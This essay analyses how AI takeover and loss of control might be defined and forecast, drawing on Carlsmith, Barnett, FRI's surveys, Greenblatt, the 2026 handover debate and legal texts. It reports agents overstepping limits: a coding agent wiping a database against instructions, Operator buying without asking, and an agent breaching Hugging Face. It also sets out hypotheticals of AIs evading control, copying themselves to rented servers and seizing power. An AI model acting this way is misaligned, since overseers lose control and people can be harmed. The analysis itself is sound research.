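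Carlsmith goes further in a later essay, *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, which prefers "loss of control" to "takeover" and uses it for cases where rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. A rogue AI is one that seeks power in ways that neither its users nor its designers intended. Voluntary transfers of power do not count, even if AIs end up running civilisation and holding most of its resources. Carlsmith gives law-abiding AI citizens as an example of AIs that are neither rogue nor under human control. A voluntary transfer can still turn out badly, but Carlsmith thinks that people working on alignment have traditionally worried too much about this and have often confused it with the danger of AIs going rogue.

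Carlsmith counts a transfer as voluntary only if nobody manipulated or coerced the people who made it. This doesn't settle how to classify transfers driven by competition. A shopkeeper who puts an AI in charge because every rival has done so acts voluntarily in the usual sense. If all shopkeepers do the same, AIs will run the retail trade, although nobody chose that outcome.

### Where the money would come from

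Barnett (2025) defends the lawful route in a later essay, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*. Before the Industrial Revolution, a small landowning class dominated most societies. It lost its dominance within one or two centuries, but many aristocrats stayed rich or grew richer, because most of the new wealth did not come at their expense. Barnett expects that humanity could lose its dominance in the same way, and calls this "peaceful human disempowerment". Disempowerment would not be peaceful if AIs stole people's wealth or made the atmosphere too hot for people to live in.

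In a comment on the essay, Lukas Finnveden doubted that AIs would ever earn enough to grow rich. Workers gained on the aristocracy through wages, he argued, but anyone can copy an AI, and competition among the copies would drive their pay down to the cost of running them. Human wages might collapse too, but humans would start out owning everything. Barnett replied that AIs could earn more than their running costs until they saturated the labour market, and that regulation might keep them scarce for much longer.

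AIs might also control wealth that they do not own. *How to Count AIs* (2026) considers "A-corps", corporations run by AIs, and accepts that successful ones would accumulate resources, perhaps until AIs controlled much of the economy. It replies that the returns from automating human work have to go somewhere, and that it is unclear whether losing power to A-corps would be worse than losing it to AI systems without A-corps. An A-corp can have a human owner, who might let the AI spend some of the company's assets on its own goals as a kind of salary. If the AI makes every decision in such a company, it controls wealth that legally belongs to a human. Anyone who defines takeover as holding "most of the resources" therefore has to specify whether "holding" means ownership or control.

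### Taking over one per cent of the world

An AI with unusual goals that is too weak to seize everything has other ways to promote its values, as Grace (2024) points out in *Partial value takeover without world takeover*. People who worry about takeover often imagine such an AI hiding its goals until it is strong enough. It could instead write, make videos or, if it talks to billions of people, subtly take its values for granted. For example, an AI that wanted red vertical stripes near the letter X could put them in a logo for an idea likely to spread. Taking over 1% of the world might be worth about 1% of the future on average, which could easily be better than a slim chance of getting all of it.

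Barnett replied that Grace could take the point further. People already "take over" small fractions of the world by earning income and owning property. More skilled people tend to earn more, and Barnett saw no sign of a level of skill above which force works better than trade. The most powerful agents might accumulate 99.999% of all wealth by trading and leave the rest alone, because stealing it would cost more than it was worth.

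Barnett's analogy was a small town that everyone else in the world could join together to rob. The robbers would then own 100% of everything instead of slightly less. Law and morality help to prevent this, but Barnett thought that even purely selfish agents might not bother, since they would gain very little from organising the theft and fighting the residents.

Other commenters doubted that conquest would remain less profitable than peaceful growth. One quoted a historical essay on why war used to be profitable. Rome's investments in things like roads and irrigation raised output per person by perhaps 25% in three centuries, while conquest raised the population under its rule from about 5 million to over 60 million. Industry reversed this, because modern war destroys the factories and skilled workers that make a territory worth having. An AI that could rebuild quickly and copy its best workers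 would lose much less by fighting, so conquest might become profitable again.

Another commenter objected that what humans own is different from what an AI could gain by a process that kills them. People might own almost nothing and still live on a planet with a mass of 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms, all of it useful to an AI that wanted raw material. Barnett answered that taking the Earth apart is economically a very distant prospect, and that people need only enough wealth to afford a habitable place, however small their share.

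The objection still shows a weakness in the example of the town, which is safe partly because nobody badly wants the land under it. Conflict over land could also start before AIs can dismantle planets. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) warns that separate human and AI economies on one planet might compete for energy, land or minerals, unless the AI economy operated entirely in space. Sufficiently capable AI might then disregard human property rights and seize all physical capital.

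Another reply was that leaving a rival with anything at all would be dangerous, because the AIs might have underestimated what people held, or people might use their tiny share to win back much more. Even if one AI saw a slight benefit in keeping humans alive, another might see a slight benefit in eliminating them and compensate the first with a trivial sum. Someone else pointed out that such bargains between superintelligent AIs might be hard to arrange.

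In the AXRP podcast interview *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights* (2026), Assadi argues that AIs that own property would have reason not to rob humans, because robbery would make property in general less secure. The argument works only if the AIs cannot easily treat human property as a separate category. Settlers in many countries made such a distinction, respecting each other's title deeds while taking land from the people who already lived there.

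*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) accepts that a superintelligence might be misaligned, acquisitive and stronger than humans, but questions whether it would prey on them. Research on human societies suggests that the strong treat the weak better when jurisdictions compete, when the weak can trade on credit, or when the strong have a stable interest in the whole society's prosperity. In the last case, a ruler lets people prosper because he expects to keep collecting a share of what they produce. This is a reason to expect that AIs would rule mildly, but it gives little reason to think they wouldn't take over.

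### What people would lose in Barnett's scenario

Bales's distinction between domination, incapacitation and disenfranchisement helps show what humans would lose if AIs grew rich lawfully. Growing rich need not make anyone else worse off. In Bales's example, a researcher who cures cancer may become wealthy, but patients benefit too.

#### Domination

Barnett's AIs would have power over people because they would employ and govern them. Whether this amounts to domination depends on what makes power legitimate. Bales discusses two views that the philosopher Amy Allen describes. On the first, power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for that person's benefit. On the second, it is domination unless the person in fact benefits, whatever the holder's motive. An AI that pays excellent wages purely to further its own strange goals dominates its staff on the first view but not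 on the second. Bales would call this domination and weigh that harm against the benefits.

AIs might also have little reason to dominate anyone. Weak AIs would be unable to, and very strong ones would gain little from human labour and have little to fear from human anger. Bales calls the range in between the "Goldilocks zone" and is unsure whether it exists. Even an AI in that range would have reason to use force only if force worked better than trade, and using it would risk retaliation by humans allied with other AIs. But AIs that only traded might still use economic pressure to get their way, as critics accuse rich countries of doing to poor ones.

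The discussion so far concerns power that AIs actually use, but Pettit thinks that power can dominate people even if it is never used. Bales agrees that AIs in control of crucial economic and military systems would plausibly dominate people in this sense, unless the AIs built institutions that restrained them. The legal system in Barnett's scenario might do this, but only if someone could enforce it against the AIs.

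#### Incapacitation

Barnett's scenario rules out incapacitation by assuming that humans thrive. Bales gives some reasons to think this is possible. A job with an AI employer could make it easier to build a good life, and AIs with modest goals would need only modest resources. The danger comes from AIs whose goals have no natural limit, or from so many AIs with modest goals that together they use up the world's resources.

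AIs could deprive people of what they need to live through lawful purchases as well as theft. One commenter asked Barnett about AIs that buy up farmland for other uses until large numbers of people cannot provide for themselves. Barnett agreed that this would be bad but thought it unlikely, because automation would create enough wealth to support everyone. People could live on dividends, asset sales, charity, help from relatives, welfare payments or jobs such as childcare, where customers may prefer a human. But in Barnett's scenario, AIs hold most of the political power, so they would decide how generous welfare was and how heavily to tax dividends.

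#### Disenfranchisement

Barnett's scenario most clearly involves this loss, since AIs would make most of the decisions that shape civilisation. Bales imagines people who keep most of the Earth's resources while AIs use the rest of the galaxy to build a civilisation of their own. The people run their own affairs but have no say in most of what happens. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether this counts as disempowerment, since the people can still create a flourishing society.

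In Barnett's mixed society, people would not even have a planet to themselves. Bales considers a similar case in a footnote and suggests that AI control there might be just if the AIs had moral status and outnumbered humans. That would not mean people today should want to create such a society. A parliament with an AI majority could be the fair result of an election, and humans could still have had good reasons not to create so many AI voters.

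*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) collects futures that end in human extinction, including one that starts similarly to Barnett's scenario. In 2030, unionised robots join the workforce as legal persons and pledge to give their earnings to charity. They soon become the main producers and consumers, and humans become a minority of voters with little power even as a bloc. The two scenarios differ in how the AIs treat people once people can no longer enforce their demands, and Barnett sets that treatment by assumption.

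### Share, means and value

This debate mixes three tests: what share of power or resources AIs hold, how they got it, and how good the result is. Barnett complained about a similar mixture in a comment on *The argument for near term human disempowerment through AI*, a paper by the philosopher Leonard Dung. In Barnett's view, the paper's definition of disempowerment does not distinguish a world where humans receive less than 1% of income but live well from one where AIs keep them poor and oppressed.

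The tests can come apart in almost any combination, and total control is different again.

| What happens | Do AIs hold most? | Do their means violate cooperative norms? | Is the future low in value? | Total control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIs earn 99% of everything, and life is good | Yes | No | No | No |
| AIs earn 99% and use it for something worthless | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| AIs seize one country by force and stop there | No | Yes | No | No |
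| AIs seize 99% by force and then govern well | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| People freely hand over everything, including the power to object, and life is good | Yes | No | No | Yes |

In the first four cases, people keep some holdings that the AIs cannot override, so the AIs do not have total control. The total-control definition therefore counts neither the lawful earnings in the top row nor an AI conquest of nearly the whole world as a takeover. It counts only the gift in the bottom row, which Carlsmith's later essay does not count as a loss of control.

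#### Share

The share test covers cases where AIs displace humans without acting together. Carlsmith points out that humans became the dominant species even though no single group of people rules the world or planned to take it over. Rival AIs could likewise end up with nearly everything between them, even if no single AI controlled very much.

However, a falling share does not mean that anyone has lost anything. Suppose AIs start with 1% of all wealth, and their wealth grows by 10% a year while human wealth grows by 3%. After 70 years, AIs own half of everything and humans are eight times as rich as at the start. After 140 years, humans own about 1% and are 63 times as rich. Nothing special happens in year 70, when the AIs' share passes 50% and the situation starts to qualify as a takeover under Carlsmith's definition, applied to wealth.

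A family's share of total wealth matters more for things in fixed supply, such as land. In this example, total wealth grows about 6,300-fold in 140 years. If land rents rose at the same rate, a family with 63 times its original income could rent only a hundredth of the land it could afford at the start. It could be unable to afford a place to live, even though it could buy much more of everything else.

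Wealth is also a poor guide to political power. A party with 51% of the seats in a parliament can usually pass every bill it wants, but an AI with 51% of the wealth may be unable to stop human legislators from taxing that wealth away. Carlsmith's definition mentions "power" and "resources" together, but for decades AIs could count as having taken over by one measure and not by the other.

Carlsmith is not entirely consistent about how much power humans can keep in an AI takeover. In his notes, he says an outcome is not a full AI takeover if some humans in the winning coalition end up with a meaningful share of the power to steer the future. But in his reply to Barnett, he calls it a takeover even if humans retain small amounts of power. Many realistic cases would fall between "small" and "meaningful".

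#### Means

Judging AIs by the means they use comes closest to separating takeover from ordinary competent action, since it distinguishes a company that wins customers from an army that seizes factories. But AIs that write the laws can make almost anything lawful. In a comment on *Gradual Disempowerment*, Ian Turner asked Barnett what "peacefully and lawfully" could mean in such a world, since people who had lost power would presumably have lost control of the courts and police too.

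Another critic imagined AIs that bribe politicians to legalise heat pollution and then cover the ocean floor with factories, which boil the oceans and kill nearly everyone. Barnett considered this both violent and unlawful. The critic replied that the AIs could use legal lobbying instead of bribes, and that people do not usually call pollution violence. Carlsmith's phrase "current human cooperative norms" handles this case better than a test of legality, because boiling the oceans violates the norms people have now even if a future parliament permits it.

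The means test can also detect a takeover too late. Carlsmith describes a spectrum from an AI that escapes a secure laboratory and seizes everything to AIs that go rogue only after they are already running the companies, courts and armies with everyone's consent. In the second case, the means are acceptable until the AIs stop obeying, and by then humans cannot stop them. A test based on share would have detected the shift in control years earlier.

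#### Value

We can infer little about who controls the future from how good it is. The future could be ruined by a human dictator without any AI takeover, or turn out very well after one. People also disagree about what is valuable. Barnett sees no moral reason to prefer biological minds to artificial ones, and expects advanced AIs to have goals as complex and interesting as human ones. Someone with different values could accept every fact in Barnett's scenario and still call the result a catastrophe. Carlsmith avoids part of this problem by using value only to decide whether a takeover is bad, not whether one has happened.

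#### Total control and the small town

Barnett's small town example shows that whether AIs have total control depends on which actions the model permits. Suppose AIs own 99.999% of everything and humans own one town. If the model permits only lawful actions, the AIs cannot decide what happens in the town, so they do not have total control. If it also permits robbery, and the AIs could rob the town together, then the town is not independent and the AIs may have total control even though they have never broken a law.

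The same reasoning applies to real towns. The rest of humanity could overrun any one of them tomorrow, but nobody concludes that it has taken them over. Billions of people would have to agree on the attack, and many would refuse or take the town's side. AIs that were copies of one another might agree much more easily, so the same 0.001% could be far less secure in a world of AIs than it is today.

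## A forecasting question about AI displacing humans

It is hard to say whether Barnett's AIs have taken over, even though the story supplies most of the facts. Forecasters have a harder job, because they have to word a question before any of the facts exist.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict important events, attempted this. In its 2022 tournament, AI specialists had thought human extinction from AI much more likely than skilled generalist forecasters did, and neither group had persuaded the other. FRI then ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which people who disagree work together to find out why. It lasted from 1 April to 31 May 2023, soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, and the results came out in March 2024.

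Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe two groups of eleven. The "sceptics" were nine superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, and two specialists. All eleven had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The "concerned" group were researchers whom FRI expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%. For eight weeks the participants read, argued online and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

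Their main question was whether AI would cause an "existential catastrophe" by 2100. They defined this as either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with world output below $1 trillion a year (about 1% of its 2022 level) or fewer than a million people alive. The discussions changed the forecasts little, with the sceptics' median rising from 0.10% to 0.12% and the concerned group's falling from 25% to 20%.

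### Displacement by 2045 or 2450

Some participants and early readers wanted to discuss AI takeover because they feared it more than mass death or economic collapse. FRI therefore added a question about "displacement" to a survey on long-term outcomes. It asked, "By what year, if ever, do you expect to agree with the following statement?" The statement was that AI has displaced humans "as the primary force that determines what happens in the ..." and now has at least as much power relative to humans "as humans had relative ...".

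The median answer was 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "Never", which Rosenberg and colleagues take to mean that those three gave displacement less than a 50% chance of ever happening.

The answers usefully show that the two groups disagreed largely about how quickly AI's abilities would turn into power, and less about how capable AI would become. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 88%. But the sceptics expected that some important tasks would still need humans and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 and then not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

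The exact dates deserve much less weight. With eleven answers, the median is the sixth, so 2450 is one person's guess. FRI also chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart forecasters in general are. The answers are also old. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but AI systems reached gold-medal scores in 2025. Some of the sceptics might give an earlier date for displacement today.

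The gap also doesn't measure how much worse one group expected the future to be, because some participants didn't regard displacement as bad. When FRI asked about severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery, the medians were fairly close, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics.

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) later called the displacement question highly imperfect. The question also covers futures in which humans choose to defer to AI advisers, and it is ambiguous if humans and AIs merge, which some sceptics thought might happen. Two people could therefore both answer 2045, one expecting AIs to take control by force and the other expecting people to follow AI advice willingly. In its summary of the project, FRI acknowledges that its definition of takeover may not match people's intuitions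 about which futures are good or bad.

The comparison with other species is also imprecise, because human power varies from one species to another. In 2023, humans could decide whether gorillas survived, but they had not managed to get rid of rats or malarial mosquitoes. An AI with as much power over us as we have over gorillas would be far more dangerous than one with as much as we have over rats. Neither would have total control over us, just as a jailer doesn't have total control over prisoners. Like Carlsmith's definition of takeover, the question also covers rival AIs that collectively displace humanity.

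### Takeovers with survivors

When the results appeared online, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt objected that the definition of existential catastrophe in FRI's main question covered only about a quarter of the catastrophe he expected from AI takeover. If that is right, a forecaster who puts 5% on FRI's definition should put about 20% on catastrophe from takeover. Greenblatt expects that, by default, the economy would grow enormously after a takeover and whoever was in power would keep some people alive. Output would not fall below $1 trillion just because AIs were producing it for other AIs.

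Greenblatt gave five examples that FRI's definition would miss:

- AIs seize the world by force and kill hundreds of millions or billions of people. The survivors get perhaps a billionth of all resources, which could still support a huge population of digital people.
- AIs gain control of an AI company, form a partnership with a powerful country and come to run it. At first, killing people would offend their human allies. Later the AIs are so strong that killing people would serve no purpose.
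- AIs negotiate for legal rights and acquire most power and resources through their work, much as in Barnett's scenario.
- AIs keep people alive for purposes of their own, such as gloating, and subject them to things they never agreed to.
- AIs kill all but a few hundred thousand people, freeze some of them, and later give humanity a moderate amount of resources.

In the last example the population does fall below a million, but it need not stay there for a million years.

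FRI replied that it had checked its results with a less extreme question, about the chance that more than 60% of humans would die within a five-year period before 2100. The median was 32% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics, so the disagreement was still large. This check addresses the worry that FRI's thresholds were too extreme, but not Greenblatt's main point, because the question also counts deaths, and AIs that ran a powerful country without killing anyone would not affect the answer.

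### Could the AIs easily kill people if they wanted to?

In all five examples, humanity loses control of the future. Greenblatt suggested that one way to check for this is to ask whether the AIs in control could easily kill or torture humans if they wanted to.

Like the total-control definition, this test does not depend on what the AIs want. But it requires much less, because it covers only power over people. For example, it does not matter whether an AI that can disable its off switch can also shut itself down.

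Without the words "in control", the test is far too broad. A self-driving car would pass it, because it could easily kill a pedestrian. An AI with a deadly pathogen could kill billions of people, but humans might be able to destroy it in return. Governments with nuclear weapons have been in a similar position for decades, and none of them rules the world. To rule out such cases, "easily" would have to mean that nobody could stop the AIs or retaliate, and someone would then have to list the human responses that count as possible, as with total control.

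Greenblatt's test is better at detecting whether people are at the AIs' mercy than whether they have a say, so it can also miss AIs that decide nearly everything. In Bales's example, AIs leave people most of the Earth and use the rest of the galaxy. Good enough defences would stop those AIs from easily hurting anyone, even though almost all of the future would belong to them. The hidden AI that wins every budget vote may have no means of torturing anyone either.

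FRI's researchers answered that the main thing to define was AI control of resources and power. Greenblatt agreed but added the condition that either nobody intended the AIs to be humanity's successors, or somebody did but the AIs are importantly misaligned. For example, the people who appointed them might later think it would have been much better to keep control. Greenblatt also counts successors that humanity chooses, such as uploaded minds, as human.

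The total-control definition has no such condition, so it counts even a willing gift of everything to a well-aligned AI as a takeover, while Greenblatt's version does not. This makes Greenblatt's version better for forecasting what people fear, but the condition also has difficulties. A junta could appoint loyal AIs to rule everyone else and never regret it. Most people would have lost all their power, yet the AIs would be the successors the junta intended. AIs could also persuade the people who appointed them that the choice was a good one. And people might not come to regret the choice until decades after a forecasting question had closed.

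Forecasters could avoid some of this by asking both when AIs will be able to do as they like with people and whether the people who let this happen will regret it. Someone who expects a benign handover in 2045 would then no longer give the same answers as someone who expects a coup that year.

### Newer questions

Surveys in 2026 still worded the question in very different ways. In February, 59 leaders and researchers working on existential risk estimated the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". Their median estimate was 25%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Their comments suggest that they interpreted the question differently. One did not count a future as disempowerment if people's considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Another excluded deliberately empowering a successor species that kept many human values. A third asked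 how much control most people have over their time even today.

In early 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who forecasts AI progress, proposed in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence to forecast a "self-sufficient AI population" rather than AI takeover itself. Cotra wants to know whether AIs could take over the world but finds this confusing to forecast directly, partly because it is unclear what counts as takeover. AIs would be self-sufficient if they could keep copying themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died. They would need robots to maintain power stations, mine quartz, make chips and put up buildings. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not within ten years.

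Self-sufficiency is clearly tied to extinction, since AIs that killed everyone before reaching it would destroy themselves too. It is less closely tied to takeover because, as Cotra points out, AIs might rule the world while still relying on people for physical work. Conversely, people could own a fully automated chip industry and keep the power to close it. Self-sufficiency would also be hard to date exactly, since a few humans might still do odd jobs for a while without anyone knowing whether the AIs could manage without them.

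The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* returns to measuring catastrophe by deaths. It reports a May and June 2026 survey of the institute's expert panel, which defines an AI catastrophe as one in which more than 10% of the world's people die within five years. The median expert put the chance of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. The survey also asked how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian by 2040. That question covers only how power is divided among humans, so a country could keep its democracy score even if its ministers did whatever an AI recommended.

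| What the question asks about | Does it count a takeover that most people survive? | Does it count people willingly deferring to AIs? |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe (2023) | Only if civilisation collapses for a million years | No |
| Displacement (2023) | Yes | Yes |
| Extinction or permanent disempowerment (2026) | Yes, if permanent | Depends on the respondent |
| Self-sufficient AI population (2026) | Only if the AIs no longer need people | Only if the AIs no longer need people |
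| Deaths of more than 10% of people (2026) | Only if more than 10% die | No |

### Handing decisions over on purpose

Willing deference became the subject of a public dispute in November 2026. The dispute had been building since October, when Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, gave a lecture at Harvard. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), Ball criticised a "silent consensus" in the industry that machines will inevitably replace humans as the driving force behind society. This replacement is very close to what FRI defines as displacement. Ball said people in the industry share this view because they think the replacement is inevitable, not because they think it is good.

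Mills (2026) then reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, an article for the news site Axios, that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Mills cited past remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, about turning "life-critical" decisions over to AI, but also noted his view that people will often want to stay in charge even if AI would decide better. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, had written that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI.

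Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) reported for Newsweek that Amodei distinguished between letting AI govern society and letting it complete a particular task from start to finish. In *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, Constantin (2026) reported that Amodei called handing over governance "a terrible idea" but had a "mixed" view of tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. Axios stood by its report. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea".

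The distinction works well for a self-driving car. The car makes every decision on the journey, but the passenger chooses the destination and a legislature can ban the car. It works less well for tasks that affect who will be able to govern later. Amodei's own example is using AI to build the next generation of AI, a task he thinks may need limits because the systems could advance faster than people can control them. Running an economy is another difficult case. Mills cites a 2024 essay in which Amodei suggested a possible future where AIs distribute resources according to what they think makes sense to reward in people. That could be administration or government, depending on who can change the rules.

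Whether an AI has total control, then, depends less on how important a decision is than on whether people can take it back. Suppose every parliament in the world votes to let an AI set the national budget and can reverse this with another vote. FRI's question might count this as displacement, since the AI now decides most of what governments do. But the AI does not have total control, because people can still overrule it. It would if the parliaments also gave up the power to reverse the decision and control over everything else. Greenblatt's condition would still exclude both cases if the AI was well aligned and the people who appointed it were content.

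The critics doubt that AI can be kept to doing tasks without also coming to govern. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) points out that people already leave some decisions to AI every time they let it write code. Mowshowitz thinks most AI companies know that a handover would be deeply unwanted but have no better plan. The only alternative Mowshowitz considers less bad is not building superintelligent AI. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (2026) proposes a less drastic limit on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, Williams (2026) reserves "handoverism" for giving an all-powerful AI ultimate control over humanity's direction, which goes far beyond delegating even important tasks. Williams argues that Anthropic's leaders have favoured such a handover.

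It is also unclear how voluntary a handover would be. In *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026), someone building AI at a large laboratory predicts that a hopefully benevolent AI will rule everyone. The employee does not prefer this outcome but sees no other option once superintelligence exists. A parliament that voted for a handover because it saw no alternative would hardly be consenting. Even an enthusiastic parliament could not consent for people born later, who would live under the AI without having had the choice.

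People might also lose the ability to take decisions back without voting to give it up. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whose biggest fear is that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Parliaments could still overrule the AI, but their members would not know when they should.

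## Permission as the test: legal definitions and an experiment with AI system administrators

Suppose a parliament asks an AI to run the national power grid, while in a neighbouring country another AI gets control of the grid by stealing passwords. The two AIs have the same amount of control, but most people would call only the second case a takeover. A definition could therefore be based on whether an AI has acted beyond what people authorised it to do, regardless of how much it controls.

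Unlike the formal models, this criterion takes into account what the human agreed to. In the two-lever model, an AI that has seized the human's lever controls 14 of 14 sets, and so do an AI and a human working together. Knowing what the human had agreed to would be enough to distinguish the two cases. Permission is also easier to check than power, because companies, hospitals and armies already keep records of who may do what. Carlsmith's definition of a rogue AI similarly depends on what the AI's users and designers intended.

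Lawmakers use the idea too, usually under the name "loss of control", but their definitions differ a good deal.

### Three legal texts

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026 and carries fines of up to $1 million per violation (CalMatters, 2025). It covers developers of "frontier models", meaning general-purpose models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

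AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text of the law, which has two main passages about control. The definition of "catastrophic risk" includes a model "evading the control of its frontier developer or user", but only if a single incident could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The list of "critical safety incidents" that developers have to report to the state includes "loss of control of a frontier model causing death or bodily injury".

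SB 53 defines twelve terms, including "property", but it doesn't define "control" or "loss of control". Chin and colleagues complain about this kind of gap. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend annual updates to the definitions that determine which models and developers count as "frontier", but it has no duty to propose definitions for the missing terms.

The European Union's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet their duties under the EU's binding AI Act. Signatories have to assess four "systemic risks". One of these is loss of control, meaning no longer being able to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

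US Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. The bill would require the Department of Energy to evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues at Apollo Research (2025) quote the bill's definition of loss of control, which lists seven kinds of behaviour, any one of which is enough. For example, an AI system meets the definition if it "operates beyond the scope intended" by its designers or operators, alters safety constraints "without authorization", or "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms". Only the last of the seven, unpredictable behaviour, mentions harm.

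| Text | What has to happen | Does someone have to suffer harm? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A developer loses control of a model | Yes, for a reportable loss of control | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Code of Practice | People lose the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | No, but the risk has to be systemic | Voluntary code under a binding law |
| AI Risk Evaluation Act | An AI breaks instructions or rules, or exceeds its intended scope | Only for unpredictable behaviour | Bill introduced in 2025 |

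Two cases show how much these texts differ. Suppose a coding agent changes a file that its user told it to leave alone, and the user restores the file a minute later. The agent broke an instruction, so this is loss of control under the Senate bill. Nobody was hurt, so the developer doesn't have to report it in California. Now suppose engineers lose the only password to a model that still works correctly. They can no longer modify the model or shut it down, which fits the wording of the EU Code. But the model has done nothing that anyone forbade, so this isn't loss of control under the Senate bill.

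The Senate bill's definition therefore comes closest to using permission as its test. The EU Code's definition depends on what people are able to do, and SB 53's depends largely on harm.

Requiring harm keeps trivial cases out, but it also excludes some that look serious. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, reported in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI attributed the breach to one of its own models, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). A California official told a hearing in August that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, the news site Mission Local reported.

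SB 53 has one category of incident that requires no injury. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. But an AI could evade control without meeting these conditions, for example by copying itself to rented servers and quietly running a profitable business there. The words "single incident" could also exclude a takeover that consists of thousands of small steps, none of which does $1 billion of damage.

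California may widen its rules. In a September 2026 executive order, Newsom told state agencies to develop recommendations on expanded incident reporting, "kill switches" and other matters by 16 November (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*). The state was still deciding how to implement SB 53 when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) examined the law in September.

### Apollo's three degrees of loss of control

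If any breach of permission counts as loss of control, the coding agent that changed one file is in the same category as an AI that conquers the world. Stix and colleagues looked for a way to grade such cases. They reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies, and picked out passages that explained in detail how an AI could cause a particular outcome. Most of these works didn't use the term "loss of control", so they compared the scenarios with four published definitions, including those in the EU Code and the Senate bill, and kept any scenario that fitted at least one.

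This left 40 scenarios, but only 12 were concrete enough for the researchers to estimate the damage. Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve failures of critical infrastructure and two engineered pandemics. The other four are a large war, a cybersecurity incident, an economic disruption and a case of human manipulation.

Stix and colleagues placed the 12 scenarios on a graph with two axes, severity and persistence. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to stop the AI from doing more damage and to halt what it has already started. From the graph they derived the three degrees introduced earlier. Deviation is easy to contain. People can eventually contain bounded loss of control, perhaps at great cost. Strict loss of control is permanent, and their main example is human extinction.

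The line between deviation and bounded loss of control is at a cost of about $1.4 billion. This figure is the $1 billion that a 2011 US government assessment of national risks used for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The scale runs from 0, for a cost of $1, to 100, for a cost of $550 trillion. The score rises with the logarithm of the cost, so each tenfold increase adds about 6.8 points, and the $1.4 billion line scores 62.

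Eight scenarios are bounded and four are strict. None is a deviation, since even the cheapest would cost about $30 billion. Stix and colleagues conclude that the term "loss of control" should not cover the kinds of mishap that already happen. In one of their examples, a coding agent wiped a company's database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. In another, a user asked OpenAI's agent Operator to find the cheapest version of a product, and it bought one without asking.

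Read literally, the EU Code could cover both mishaps, because the users could not "reliably direct" the system. Stix and colleagues reject this reading for two reasons. The better one is that the Code deals with systemic risks, which must have a significant impact on the EU market, and one lost database doesn't. The other is that no concrete scenario in the literature is so small. This is weaker evidence, because people who write about the future dangers of AI describe what worries them, and would have little reason to mention a lost database even if it counted as loss of control.

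The graph is less useful for grading takeovers. Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes, so all 12 points lie on a diagonal line. They thought the two measures were close enough for these 12 scenarios, but the method cannot represent a permanent takeover that does little economic damage. The hidden AI that wins every budget vote might be an example. A takeover could even make the world richer, as in Barnett's scenario, and an estimate of economic damage would then miss it.

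Stix and colleagues also left human disempowerment out of their study because they considered it too uncertain, so all four scenarios at the top of their scale are extinctions. Greenblatt's takeovers with survivors have no clear place on it. The three degrees would help a policymaker plan for disasters, but a forecaster could not use them to decide whether AIs had taken over.

Small breaches may still be informative. Stix and colleagues describe loss of control as a "creeping problem", where it may be hard to identify when people lost it, and suggest that some deviations could be early warnings. For example, an agent that ignores an instruction about a database might also ignore one about a power station. Judging whether it would requires evidence about how the agent behaves, not just how much damage the first mishap caused.

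### Active and passive loss

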